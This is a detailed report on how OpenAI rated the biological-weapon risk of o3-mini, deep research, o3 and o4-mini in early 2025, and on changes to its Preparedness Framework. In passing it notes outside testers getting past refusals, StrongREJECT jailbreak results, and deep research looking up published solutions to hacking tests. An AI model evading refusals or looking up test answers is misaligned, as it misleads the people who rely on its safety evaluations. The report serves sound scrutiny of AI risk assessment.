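# OpenAI's biological risk ratings for o3-mini, deep research, o3 and o4-mini, January to April 2025

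## How OpenAI rated biological risk, and o3-mini's rating in January 2025

Between 31 January and 16 April 2025, OpenAI published three safety reports on four new AI models: o3-mini, deep research, o3 and o4-mini. In each report, OpenAI rated how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It had promised not to release a model above a certain level of risk, and it rated all four low enough to release. But in the second report, the *deep research system card*, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

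A system card is a report in which a developer describes the safety tests it ran on a model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. OpenAI writes its own cards and sets its own ratings, but for biology it brought in outside specialists to help write questions and provide a human baseline. OpenAI (2025) published the first of the three cards on 31 January. It covers o3-mini, a fast model that is particularly good at coding. o3-mini is a reasoning model, which means OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make it work through a problem at length before it answers.

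### Version 1 of the Preparedness Framework

The rating followed the rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a policy dated 18 December 2023. OpenAI wrote it to address catastrophic risk, defined as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people. OpenAI tracked four kinds of capability under the policy: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

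Every category had four levels, which for CBRN differed mostly in whom a model could help. A model rated Low was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gave experts "meaningfully improved assistance", enough to make them better able to create a known threat. A High model enabled "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a threat, and OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course. A Critical model extended this help to anyone, even people without training.

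A model also counts as High if it "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector", and as Critical if the new threat is highly dangerous, comparable to the worst class of agents on the US government's list. Critical also covers a model that could carry out the whole process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

In all three cards, OpenAI gave the same reasons for where it drew the line between Medium and High. It considered helping experts a limited risk because they already know a great deal and have reputations to lose. It considered helping people with basic training a major increase in accessibility that "requires drastic action", especially in biology and chemistry, where materials are less of an obstacle. It also called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them.

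OpenAI used these levels to decide whether it could release a model or develop it further. It could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was Medium or below, and could continue development only if that risk was High or below. If a model was rated High, OpenAI had to hold it back until refusals, a restriction to trusted users or some other measure brought the risk down to Medium, and had to harden its security against theft of the model.

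Because the limits apply after safeguards, OpenAI tests two variants. The launch model has safety training and is the one users get. The helpful-only model is an internal variant that OpenAI trains to answer even unsafe requests and does not release. (The o3-mini card uses the terms "post-mitigation" and "pre-mitigation" for these.) A launch model that refuses a dangerous question scores zero on it even if it could have answered, and a user who got around the refusals would then get that answer. OpenAI therefore committed to measuring the "worst known case", using prompts and extra training to bring out as much ability as possible.

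OpenAI's Preparedness team runs what it calls indicator evaluations and maps the results to possible risk levels. When a score crosses an indicator threshold, or looks close to doing so, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) examines the data further and recommends a level. OpenAI's leadership then decides the rating, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and can act without the group.

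### From a human trial to question sets

The most direct way to learn whether a model helps novices is to give it to some of them and compare their work with that of others who lack it. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The sample scorecard in OpenAI's 2023 framework describes a hypothetical trial of this kind. Biology undergraduates, and separately biologists with doctorates, write instructions for a biological agent using either a search engine alone or a search engine and a model.

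OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial along these lines. Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people at student level, worked through five written tasks. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, and with about 25 people in each arm, the study could have detected only very large effects. The students, who are the closest match to the people in the High definition, used the ordinary GPT-4, which sometimes refused to answer, while the experts used a research version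 that answered directly.

In this study, OpenAI's staff found that a quick search could already turn up much dangerous information, yet bioterrorism has been rare. They inferred that the bottleneck is probably access to a laboratory and the expertise to use it, a view that reappears in the o3-mini card. They also wrote that it was "not yet clear what level of increased information access would actually be dangerous".

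Trials with people are expensive and expose every participant to sensitive material. For o3-mini, OpenAI relied mainly on sets of questions that a model can answer by itself. Most of these sets also appear in the later system cards.

The long-form questions come from the same line of research as the 2024 trial. OpenAI designed them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. They cover what OpenAI treats as the five stages of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The helpful-only version of OpenAI's o1-preview model grades the written answers against detailed rubrics. OpenAI compared the model's grades with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the rubrics and the grader based on the results.

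Three of the other sets are about troubleshooting, that is, working out why a laboratory procedure has failed:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied 350 virology questions, which combine text with other material such as images. The model picks one answer from several. OpenAI compares the result with an average human score, for which the o3-mini card has no figure in its text; OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, puts it at 40%.
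- ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions that OpenAI adapted from a public set by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each presents a common published protocol with a serious error in it and the result that the error would produce, and the model must explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI took away the multiple-choice options to make the test harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience sat it for comparison.
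- BioLP-Bench is a published benchmark with 800 questions, all from 11 protocols. As *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) describes it, the test's author puts a critical mistake into a protocol and the model must find the step responsible.

The last recurring set, also from Gryphon Scientific, tests tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from laboratory work and seldom write down. Its multiple-choice questions cover the same five stages. OpenAI intended the answers to be obscure to anyone who has not tried the procedure or does not know people in the field.

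### What o3-mini scored

Helpful-only o3-mini reached OpenAI's mark on the long-form questions at four of the five stages, all except ideation. The mark was a pass rate above 20%, or twice the rate of GPT-4o, an earlier model. It looks like an indicator threshold, though OpenAI does not say which risk level it indicates. OpenAI also said the test was approaching saturation, when models score too well for a test to distinguish between them. The launch model reliably refused these questions.

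The other four sets have a human baseline:

| Test | Human baseline | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | 53% (launch) |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | 23% (launch), 18% (helpful-only) |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% (expert) | at the baseline (both variants) |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | 68% (helpful-only), below 63% (launch) |

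The table uses different kinds of baseline, which makes it harder to interpret. A median is the score of a typical expert. The 80th percentile is the score that four in five experts do not exceed, so helpful-only o3-mini did better on the tacit knowledge questions than most people with doctorates. A consensus baseline is presumably the score for the answers the experts agreed on as a group, and o3-mini did not reach it on either test that has one.

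The launch version of o1, OpenAI's earlier and larger reasoning model, beat o3-mini on virology. It scored 59%, 18 points above GPT-4o. That puts GPT-4o, which lacked the new reasoning training, at about 41%, just above the human average. The helpful-only version of o3-mini came first on tacit knowledge, but OpenAI noted that all the models did about equally well.

o3-mini's weak result was on ProtocolQA, where the model has to write a remedy in its own words. Both variants scored around half of what the median scientist did, or less. Both matched the experts on BioLP-Bench, which also requires written answers. That counts against the conclusion that o3-mini could recognise right answers but not come up with them, although the gap between its multiple-choice and ProtocolQA scores fits it. OpenAI gave BioLP-Bench less weight than ProtocolQA because it was less diverse and less thoroughly verified.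 A set of 50 open-ended tacit knowledge questions, which OpenAI treated as background, showed only that o3-mini did about as well as the o1 models.

On ProtocolQA, the helpful-only model scored 18%, five points lower than the launch model, although a helpful-only model is supposed to show the most that a model can do. The gap is about five of the 108 questions, so it may be chance, or the training that removed the refusals may have made the model less capable. OpenAI does not explain it. Because the launch model scored higher, 18% cannot be the limit of what o3-mini could do on this test.

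OpenAI says in general terms that its results are a lower bound on what a model can do. A score reflects only the prompts and tools that testers tried, and better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more. People who used a model for weeks or months might also get more from it than a short study can show. The error margins cover only how much a model's answers vary between attempts at the same questions, and OpenAI warns that they can be too narrow for small sets of questions.

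### The human studies, and a test without results

OpenAI also had 46 biology experts compare answers from several models with answers by human experts, across thousands of pairs, and judge which was more accurate, easier to understand and easier to carry out in a laboratory. The human answers were strong because OpenAI drew them from the three best that experts with internet access had given to each question in an earlier study. Helpful-only o3-mini beat both these answers and o1 on all three measures. This is probably the most worrying biology result in the card, although the judges rated how easy a procedure looked on paper without carrying it out.

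In the other study, seven biology experts answered the long-form questions over a week with access to helpful-only o3-mini. All seven found it significantly useful beyond the internet. Four said that it sped up their searches and gave them information they would not have found online, while one valued it mainly as a starting point. The model also invented some details. In its table of tests, OpenAI describes this study as a comparison of experts with and without the model, but the results it published are the opinions of seven people who all had it. Those opinions don't measure how much the model improved the experts' answers.

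OpenAI also tested o3-mini as an agent, a program that acts on a computer without step-by-step direction. The test had three routine tasks that a laboratory assistant might do online. With a browser, the helpful-only version succeeded in 92% of its attempts at two of the tasks and failed every attempt at the third. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet fully automate this kind of work.

The same table lists an exercise in which experts would test whether models help design new chemical or biological threats, but no results follow. The omission matters because helping an expert develop a novel threat was one of the two ways a model could reach High. OpenAI's summary of the biology findings deals with experts reproducing known threats and with non-experts, but not with novel threats.

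OpenAI used a more direct method for nuclear and radiological weapons. Ten specialists learned the framework's definitions, held 123 conversations with helpful-only o3-mini and rated each one against the four levels. They rated 54 conversations Medium and 61 Low. They first rated the remaining eight High, but reviewers later lowered all of those to Medium or Low. The biology section contains no such ratings, so it is harder to see how OpenAI got from scores to a level there.

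### Why Medium

The SAG recommended a Medium rating for CBRN. As a precaution, it gave the launch model the same rating as the helpful-only model, even though the launch model refused many of the dangerous questions. The Medium rating allowed OpenAI to release o3-mini under the framework. OpenAI listed safeguards it considered appropriate for a Medium model, including removing sensitive material from the training data, teaching the model when to refuse, and monitoring more closely for misuse.

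OpenAI had already given its o1 models the same medium CBRN rating as o3-mini in September 2024, when it was the highest level the company had assigned to any model, according to Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons, comes with 'medium risk'* (2024). The reasoning was similar too. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reports that the o1 models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, but that non-experts could not use them to create one. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI explained that it distinguished between experts and non-experts because making a biological threat takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot yet replace".

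That is a claim about what novices can do at a laboratory bench, and OpenAI published no test of it. The participants in both human studies were experts. The question sets measure what a model can write or select, which is only indirect evidence about laboratory skill. The ProtocolQA scores support OpenAI's view, but the tacit knowledge scores, on questions meant for people with practical experience, are harder to reconcile with it. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post about o1-preview on the forum LessWrong, had already asked what evidence OpenAI had that a model could not help novices with hands-on skills, and noted that the company was still developing a laboratory test of this. The claim may well have been right, and the 2024 trial gave some reason to think that information was not the main obstacle. But in January 2025 the claim rested more on a general argument about where the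 difficulty lies than on a measurement of o3-mini.

The biology section of the o3-mini card also doesn't give a score that would have meant High, so readers can't tell how much better the model would have had to do to get that rating. OpenAI compares o3-mini's results with human baselines, but it never says that a model would be rated High if it beat the median scientist on ProtocolQA, for instance, or the expert consensus on tacit knowledge. In the cybersecurity section of its next card, OpenAI did say that the results of that card's model passed a Medium indicator threshold and fell short of a High one, although it gave no number for either.

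## The February 2025 deep research card: "on the cusp" but rated Medium

OpenAI released deep research on 2 February 2025, two days after o3-mini. The ChatGPT tool spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web, then writes a report with citations. It runs on an early version of o3, a larger reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI trained this version with reinforcement learning to search, open pages, read files and run code, with another model grading its answers. While o3-mini could help a user understand a source, deep research can also find sources and combine them.

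### A system card 23 days after launch

At first, only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use the tool, and they were limited to 100 queries a month. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), said little about safety beyond promising "even more rigorous testing" in the weeks ahead. In an update a day later, OpenAI said it had tested the early version of o3 and rated it Medium. It also promised to publish a system card when it extended access to Plus, its $20-a-month plan.

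OpenAI published the card and extended deep research to all paying ChatGPT users on 25 February. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, linked to the card that day and noted that Plus users got 10 queries a month. Engadget's *OpenAI expands Deep Research to all paying ChatGPT users* adds that business and education customers also got access, and that the Pro limit rose to 120.

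Several outside observers objected to the gap. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 47* pointed out that without a card, nobody outside OpenAI could know how the model had done on the company's safety tests. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* reports that OpenAI said it had tested the underlying model and checked whether browsing added risk, but only after the newsletter's journalist asked. He complained that a $200 subscription was apparently "enough of a barrier to warrant skipping normal safety protocols".

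The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the longest case, in *We’re in Deep Research*. He thought the tool was probably safe, but that releasing it went strongly against the spirit of commitments AI companies had made at the White House and in Seoul to publish safety information with significant new models. He argued that the release was not very limited in the ways that mattered most, because anyone willing to pay could get access. He also noticed that OpenAI seemed not to have used deep research when it tested o3-mini, although the two came out two days apart. He quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who supported releasing models in stages but added that this "doesn’t mean 'anything goes as long as it’s 200/month'".

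OpenAI gave two explanations. According to Mowshowitz, the company tests a model under its framework before even a limited release, but considers itself obliged to share the results only when the model reaches Plus users, free users or outside developers. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had found ways to improve its methods during early testing, and that it used the time before widening access for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks".

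More testing is a good reason to delay wider access, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the results it already had on 2 February. For more than three weeks, Pro subscribers used the model while the public knew only that it was rated Medium. OpenAI then described it as close to High. OpenAI does not say when it reached that view, which may have come from the extra testing.

### The rating and the warning

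The first of the card's two main claims about biology was the same as January's. Deep research could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat, and that made it Medium. (OpenAI also rated the model Medium in its other three categories. It was the company's first Medium in cybersecurity.)

OpenAI also made a new claim in the deep research card, that several of its biology tests suggested its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. A model that gave such help would be rated High. OpenAI expected capabilities to keep rising rapidly and models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

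OpenAI's warning that deep research was on the cusp of High was compatible with its Medium rating, because the model was still below the High threshold. Version 1 of the Preparedness Framework allowed the release of a Medium model however close it was to that threshold, so the warning did not stop the release. OpenAI said it was investing more in safeguards and developing harder, more realistic tests. It also urged others to prepare for a world with far lower informational barriers to creating biological threats, for example by securing the physical materials needed to make them. The measures against CBRN misuse that it listed for deep research were much the same as those for o3-mini.

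In the February card, OpenAI also did not repeat an important statement from its *o3-mini system card* that models "do not enable non-experts" because they cannot replace laboratory skills. OpenAI did not explain the omission.

### Deep research's scores next to o3-mini's

If OpenAI changed its language because of the tests, deep research should have scored clearly higher on them than o3-mini. The card has results for five of the tests from January, plus the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 1,520 published multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge.

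| Test | o3-mini | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | reached OpenAI's mark at four of five stages (helpful-only) | above 20% at all five stages (helpful-only, no browsing) |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53% (launch) | 55% (launch, browsing), 62% (helpful-only, browsing) |
| BioLP-Bench | at the 38.4% expert baseline | above the baseline |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 23% (launch), 18% (helpful-only) | 28% (launch, browsing), 27% (launch, no browsing) |
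| Tacit knowledge | 68% (helpful-only) | 68% and 72% (probably without and with browsing) |
| WMDP biology | 86% | 90% (both variants, browsing) |

Deep research did at least as well as o3-mini on every test, but most of the gains were small. On the long-form questions, the helpful-only model also scored above 20% at the ideation stage, which o3-mini had not done. OpenAI again noted that this test was close to saturation. The launch model refused the questions and scored zero.

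On virology, the launch version of deep research scored 55%, only two points above o3-mini even with a browser, and below the 59% scored by the launch version of o1. The helpful-only version set a new high of 62%. Both scores are well above the human average, but so was o1's, and OpenAI had rated o1 Medium.

Deep research presumably scored 72% on the tacit knowledge evaluation with browsing and 68% without it, though OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt. OpenAI lists the scores "with and without browsing" as "68% and 72%", which suggests the reverse, but then reports a 4% uplift from browsing. If so, deep research without browsing only matched helpful-only o3-mini, and its whole gain over that model came from browsing. Even 72% is below the 80% expert consensus.

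The models were weakest on ProtocolQA, where deep research still scored 14 points below the median scientist. As with o3-mini, the launch model scored higher than the helpful-only model, and OpenAI again does not explain why.

The five-point gain on ProtocolQA also proves little by itself. If the 108 questions are treated as a random sample of all possible questions of this kind, the standard error of a 28% score is √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 108), or about 4.3 percentage points, by this report's calculation, not OpenAI's. The 95% margin is then about 8 points either way, so another set of 108 questions could have produced a score of 20% or 36%. OpenAI's margins don't include this uncertainty because they cover only repeated attempts at the same questions.

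Both models answered the same questions, however, so a hard set would have lowered both scores, and the comparison is more reliable than the margin of error on a single score suggests. How much more reliable depends on how many answers differed between the models. The five-point gap is about five questions. Suppose each model tried every question once. If deep research solved everything o3-mini solved plus five more, a split that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time between equally good models. If deep research instead gained 15 questions and lost 10, a gap at least that large would occur about 40% of the time. OpenAI did not publish results by question, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

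The scores are consistent with a modest improvement over o3-mini, but they don't look like a jump from "not enabled" to "on the cusp". Nearly all the differences favor deep research, and the WMDP set is large enough for a four-point gain to be more than noise. But most of that gain also seems to come from browsing, since the launch model scored 3% more with a browser than without one.

On StrongREJECT, an academic test of prompts designed to get around refusals, the launch model avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time, compared with 99% for o1 and 89% for GPT-4o. Outside testers got past some refusals in the areas they tried. Neither result is specific to biology, but together they are a reason to take the helpful-only scores seriously even though the launch model usually refused.

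### Browsing and contamination

Because deep research can browse the web, testing it raises a problem that o3-mini did not pose in the same form. If the answers to a test are online, the model may look them up during the test and score highly without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI calls this contamination, and keeping the questions out of the training data is no longer enough to prevent it.

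The effect was large in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested deep research on hacking exercises, many of which have published solutions, and in many attempts the model found crucial steps or the full answer online. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 39% on college-level exercises and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional-level ones. The model with a browser then did no better than the model without one, within the margin of error.

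Contamination was much less of a concern in biology. SecureBio's virology questions and Gryphon Scientific's tacit knowledge questions had never appeared online, so the model could not look up the answers. Browsing could help only by turning up relevant information, which is what a real user would want. ProtocolQA, BioLP-Bench and WMDP draw on published material, but OpenAI found that the launch model's scores on them differed by only one to three points with and without a browser, so the model was probably not looking up many answers.

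That comparison can't detect answers the model memorised in training, because a memorised answer helps equally with or without a browser. It also compares the same model with and without internet access, so it doesn't measure uplift, which for a risk rating means how much the model adds for a person who already has the internet.

The results least exposed to contamination are also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the questions are kept secret. In 2024, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* had already objected that outsiders could not judge how hard the tacit knowledge set was without sample questions.

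### What the experts found

In January OpenAI listed an exercise on new chemical and biological threats but gave no results. The February card included results. Biosecurity experts from the company Signature Science tested whether the helpful-only model could help conceive novel biological threats, and none of the 31 design scenarios analyzed reached High or Critical.

The experts judged that o1 was good at gathering relevant knowledge, while deep research could connect separate sources and apply the ideas in a new way. They called this a meaningful uplift over o1, but deep research could not produce an answer they considered both novel and technically feasible.

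This is the card's best evidence for a rating below High, because it directly addresses whether the model could enable an expert to develop a novel threat, one of the two routes to High. But OpenAI does not say how many experts took part or how they rated the scenarios. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, zero successes in 31 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9% (author's arithmetic).

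A model can also be rated High for helping people with only basic training, the group that the "on the cusp" warning was about. The evidence on this group is much thinner. A different group of experts, with access to both the launch model and the helpful-only model, told OpenAI that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by deep research to create a biological threat. They based this on limited use of the model and on evaluation results that OpenAI showed them, so their opinion is only partly independent of those results.

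The experts' wording also sets a different standard from OpenAI's. In the same card, OpenAI describes the High threshold as being able to "meaningfully help" novices. A model could give a novice a lot of meaningful help without leaving them "fully enabled". The experts' view therefore fits a Medium rating, but it would also fit a model that had just reached High as OpenAI describes it.

No novices took part in any biology study in the card. OpenAI also reported no repeat of January's two human studies.

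### What changed in 25 days

Between 31 January and 25 February, OpenAI went from saying that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats to saying that they were close to meaningfully helping them do so. The published scores explain little of this change, because the January scores supported the warning almost as well. o1 and o3-mini already did well on the tests where deep research did well, and deep research was still far behind scientists on the one test where o1 and o3-mini had been weak.

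The expert evidence doesn't explain the "on the cusp" statement either. Signature Science's most favourable comments were about new ideas for experts, and the only reported opinion about novices was reassuring.

The remaining possibility is the expected trend, which OpenAI gave as its reason for the forecast. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, so OpenAI knew that a stronger model was coming. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was looking ahead to that model and had also become more cautious about scores that had been high for months, though it may have had other results that it did not publish. Dropping the sentence about laboratory skills fits this explanation, because that sentence had implied a barrier that better answers alone would not remove. But OpenAI reported no laboratory evidence in either card, so nothing it published shows that this barrier had become lower.

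There is a good case for issuing such a warning before the evidence is conclusive, because safeguards take time to build and proof that a model helps novices could come only after one has already helped them. But outsiders had no way to check this warning. OpenAI did not say which tests had led to it or what scores would count as High, and it gave no date or probability for "near future".

In April, OpenAI rated the finished o3 below High. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in July, less than five months after the forecast. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the product as a combination of deep research and Operator, a tool that carries out tasks in a web browser. The forecast came true in the sense that OpenAI soon applied the High level, but with no published threshold, OpenAI itself decided whether the level had been reached.

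## The April 2025 framework and the rating of o3 and o4-mini

On 15 April 2025, seven weeks after warning that its models were close to High, OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with new rules on what High means. Version 2 describes the rating procedure in more detail than version 1 and changes which kinds of biological help count as dangerous. On 16 April, OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, and rated both below High under the new rules.

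### What counts as High and Critical

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept High and Critical. It also narrowed the category from CBRN to biological and chemical threats. It left nuclear and radiological threats for further research, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. OpenAI prioritizes biology, where the potential harm is greater, and uses its biology tests to rate the whole category.

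| What the model makes possible | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert creates a known threat | Medium | below High |
| Someone with basic training creates a known threat | High | High |
| An expert develops a novel threat | High | below High |
| An expert develops a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
| Anyone, even without training, creates a known threat | Critical | High (by implication) |
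| The model completes the whole process without human intervention | Critical | Critical |

In version 2, OpenAI deleted the clause in High about helping experts develop novel threats of any severity, rather than moving it to Critical. Critical already covered highly dangerous novel threats in version 1, and OpenAI kept that clause almost unchanged. A model that helped an expert develop a new but less dangerous threat would have been High under version 1, but crosses neither threshold in version 2.

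In version 1, OpenAI worried about weak novel threats because it regarded them as an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which defences such as vaccines are much weaker or don't exist. OpenAI does not answer that argument in version 2, and its change log does not mention the deletion. Under the new general definitions, High capabilities increase existing risks and Critical ones create unprecedented risks. A weak novel threat fits neither description well, so the deletion is consistent with those definitions.

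In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that the change log was incomplete, but he approved of the biology thresholds, which he thought OpenAI had "strengthened". That description fits the novice clause, but not the two kinds of help that OpenAI moved to a lower level or removed.

A model now reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI uses "counterfactual" to mean compared with what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the best one already on the market, each improvement might look too small for any model to reach High.

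The definition is still vague about how many novices a model must help. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that it could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. For a weapon that could kill thousands, helping even 0.01% might matter, but a test of a few dozen people would almost certainly miss an effect that rare.

### Rating capability instead of remaining risk

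OpenAI said it removed Low and Medium because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), added that each of the two remaining thresholds comes with specific commitments. OpenAI's reason for removing the levels is accurate for releases, since version 1 treated Low and Medium models alike. Mowshowitz still regretted losing the lower levels, because they had helped people think about how models compared.

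The loss is limited for biology, because OpenAI had given o1, o3-mini and deep research the same Medium rating despite their differences. But outsiders learn even less from "not High", which covers everything from a model no more useful than a textbook to one just short of helping novices.

Version 1's release limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Under version 2, OpenAI rates the capability itself and can release a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it will halt further development of a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

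In the Fortune report *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) presented the new release rule as a departure from OpenAI's earlier limit of Medium. Mowshowitz called it a "rather large retreat" but concluded that little had changed in practice. Version 1 had also allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model once safeguards had reduced the risk. His main doubt was whether the safeguards would hold.

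Separating capability from safeguards is an improvement in one respect. Under version 1, OpenAI judged safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the launch model. It now calls that approach "flawed", and Stein-Perlman agreed. He objected that in the new version OpenAI never says how confident it must be that the safeguards are good enough.

### From test scores to a decision

The new procedure begins with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, that serve as proxies for a dangerous capability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance to signal that a model may have reached High or Critical. As before, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available.

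OpenAI's staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG, which has three main options:

- It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend the matching safeguards.
- It can find that the model has not crossed one, if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, and recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour), outside evaluations or laboratory studies.

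The SAG does not have to follow the scores mechanically, because OpenAI also allows "holistic judgment", for example about how reliable a test is.

Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must also prepare a Safeguards Report. The report describes how someone could cause severe harm with the model, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards or call for stronger ones, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards before a formal finding.

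OpenAI says it needs automated tests to keep up with its models, which it now improves more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Mowshowitz accepted that automated tests were inevitable, but he called relying on them alone "a super unwise thing to do anywhere near the borderline", which is where OpenAI placed its own models in biology. He wanted deep dives whenever there was any doubt.

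Stein-Perlman raised the related problem that OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, but ruling out a dangerous capability requires an upper bound. A company could get one by adding a safety margin to the scores to allow for later improvements in prompting and tools. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, but does not commit to a margin of any size.

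Two of version 1's promises also became weaker:

- **Fine-tuning:** OpenAI had promised to test versions of a model with extra training for a particular kind of misuse. It now ties such tests to the access it expects users to have, for instance when it plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Goldman and Kahn report, though he was happy overall to see an update.
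- **Audits:** OpenAI had promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. It now plans outside evaluation when it decides that a release warrants it and when such testing is available and feasible.

Stein-Perlman said OpenAI had ignored both of the original promises, and he called the new text on outside review "weaker but more honest". If he is right, the changes made little difference to actual testing. But outsiders can no longer hold the company to the original promises. The promise to test fine-tuned models mattered for biology, where OpenAI was already warning that a little more capability could change the rating.

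### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

OpenAI also added a clause that allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with evidence to support that claim.

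The argument is that OpenAI's safeguards do less good once people can get the same help elsewhere. If a novice could use a competitor's equally capable model, a refusal from ChatGPT would not prevent much.

The critics Goldman and Kahn quoted saw the clause as a sign of competitive pressure. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said that the "race to the bottom is speeding up". The article quotes OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements but omits the conditions in the next sentence of the announcement.

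Mowshowitz was more sympathetic to the clause, which he thought could create good incentives because OpenAI would have to draw attention to a rival's recklessness. But he wanted OpenAI to name the rival and explain what the rival had done wrong. He also feared that two companies might each claim to be the more careful one. He suggested that a trusted third party check that OpenAI's model was no more capable than the rival's and that its safeguards were clearly stronger. Stein-Perlman also welcomed the clause, though he did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's.

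The conditions make the clause much narrower than the criticism in Fortune suggests. The weak point is that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The first condition is also easier to meet when the market is already more dangerous, so several companies could each lower their safeguards a little and conclude that their own change made no real difference.

For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI had no need of the clause, because it did not rate either model High.

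### The rating of o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, the first under version 2 of the framework. The SAG found that neither model reached High in any category. In biology, OpenAI again concluded that the models could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known threat. That conclusion had previously been the basis for a Medium rating, but version 2 no longer included that level.

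OpenAI then repeated its February "on the cusp" warning almost word for word. The February text already used the terms "novices" and "known" threats, which appear in version 2's definition of High but not in version 1's. OpenAI may therefore have been working with the new definition by February.

The card has results for four biology tests, all of which OpenAI had also used for o3-mini and deep research. In the text, OpenAI mostly reports whether the models passed a baseline and doesn't give exact scores.

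| Test | Baseline | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | 20% (OpenAI's mark) | both helpful-only models above it at all five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average expert) | all versions above it |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | only helpful-only o3 with browsing above the median, none above the consensus |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | all plotted versions above 63%, none above 80% |

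The first two tests could hardly have affected the rating. Helpful-only deep research had already scored above 20% at every stage of the long-form test, and OpenAI again said this test was reaching saturation. The launch models refused to help with operational planning. On virology, even the older GPT-4o scored above the human average, so passing that baseline did not distinguish the new models from older ones.

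Scores changed most on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can explain how to fix a failed procedure. It had been the models' weak point, and the launch version of deep research had scored only 28% with browsing. One version of o3 now did better than the median scientist. That version was not available to users, but it was close to the kind of model OpenAI says it should test, one with its best tools and almost no refusals.

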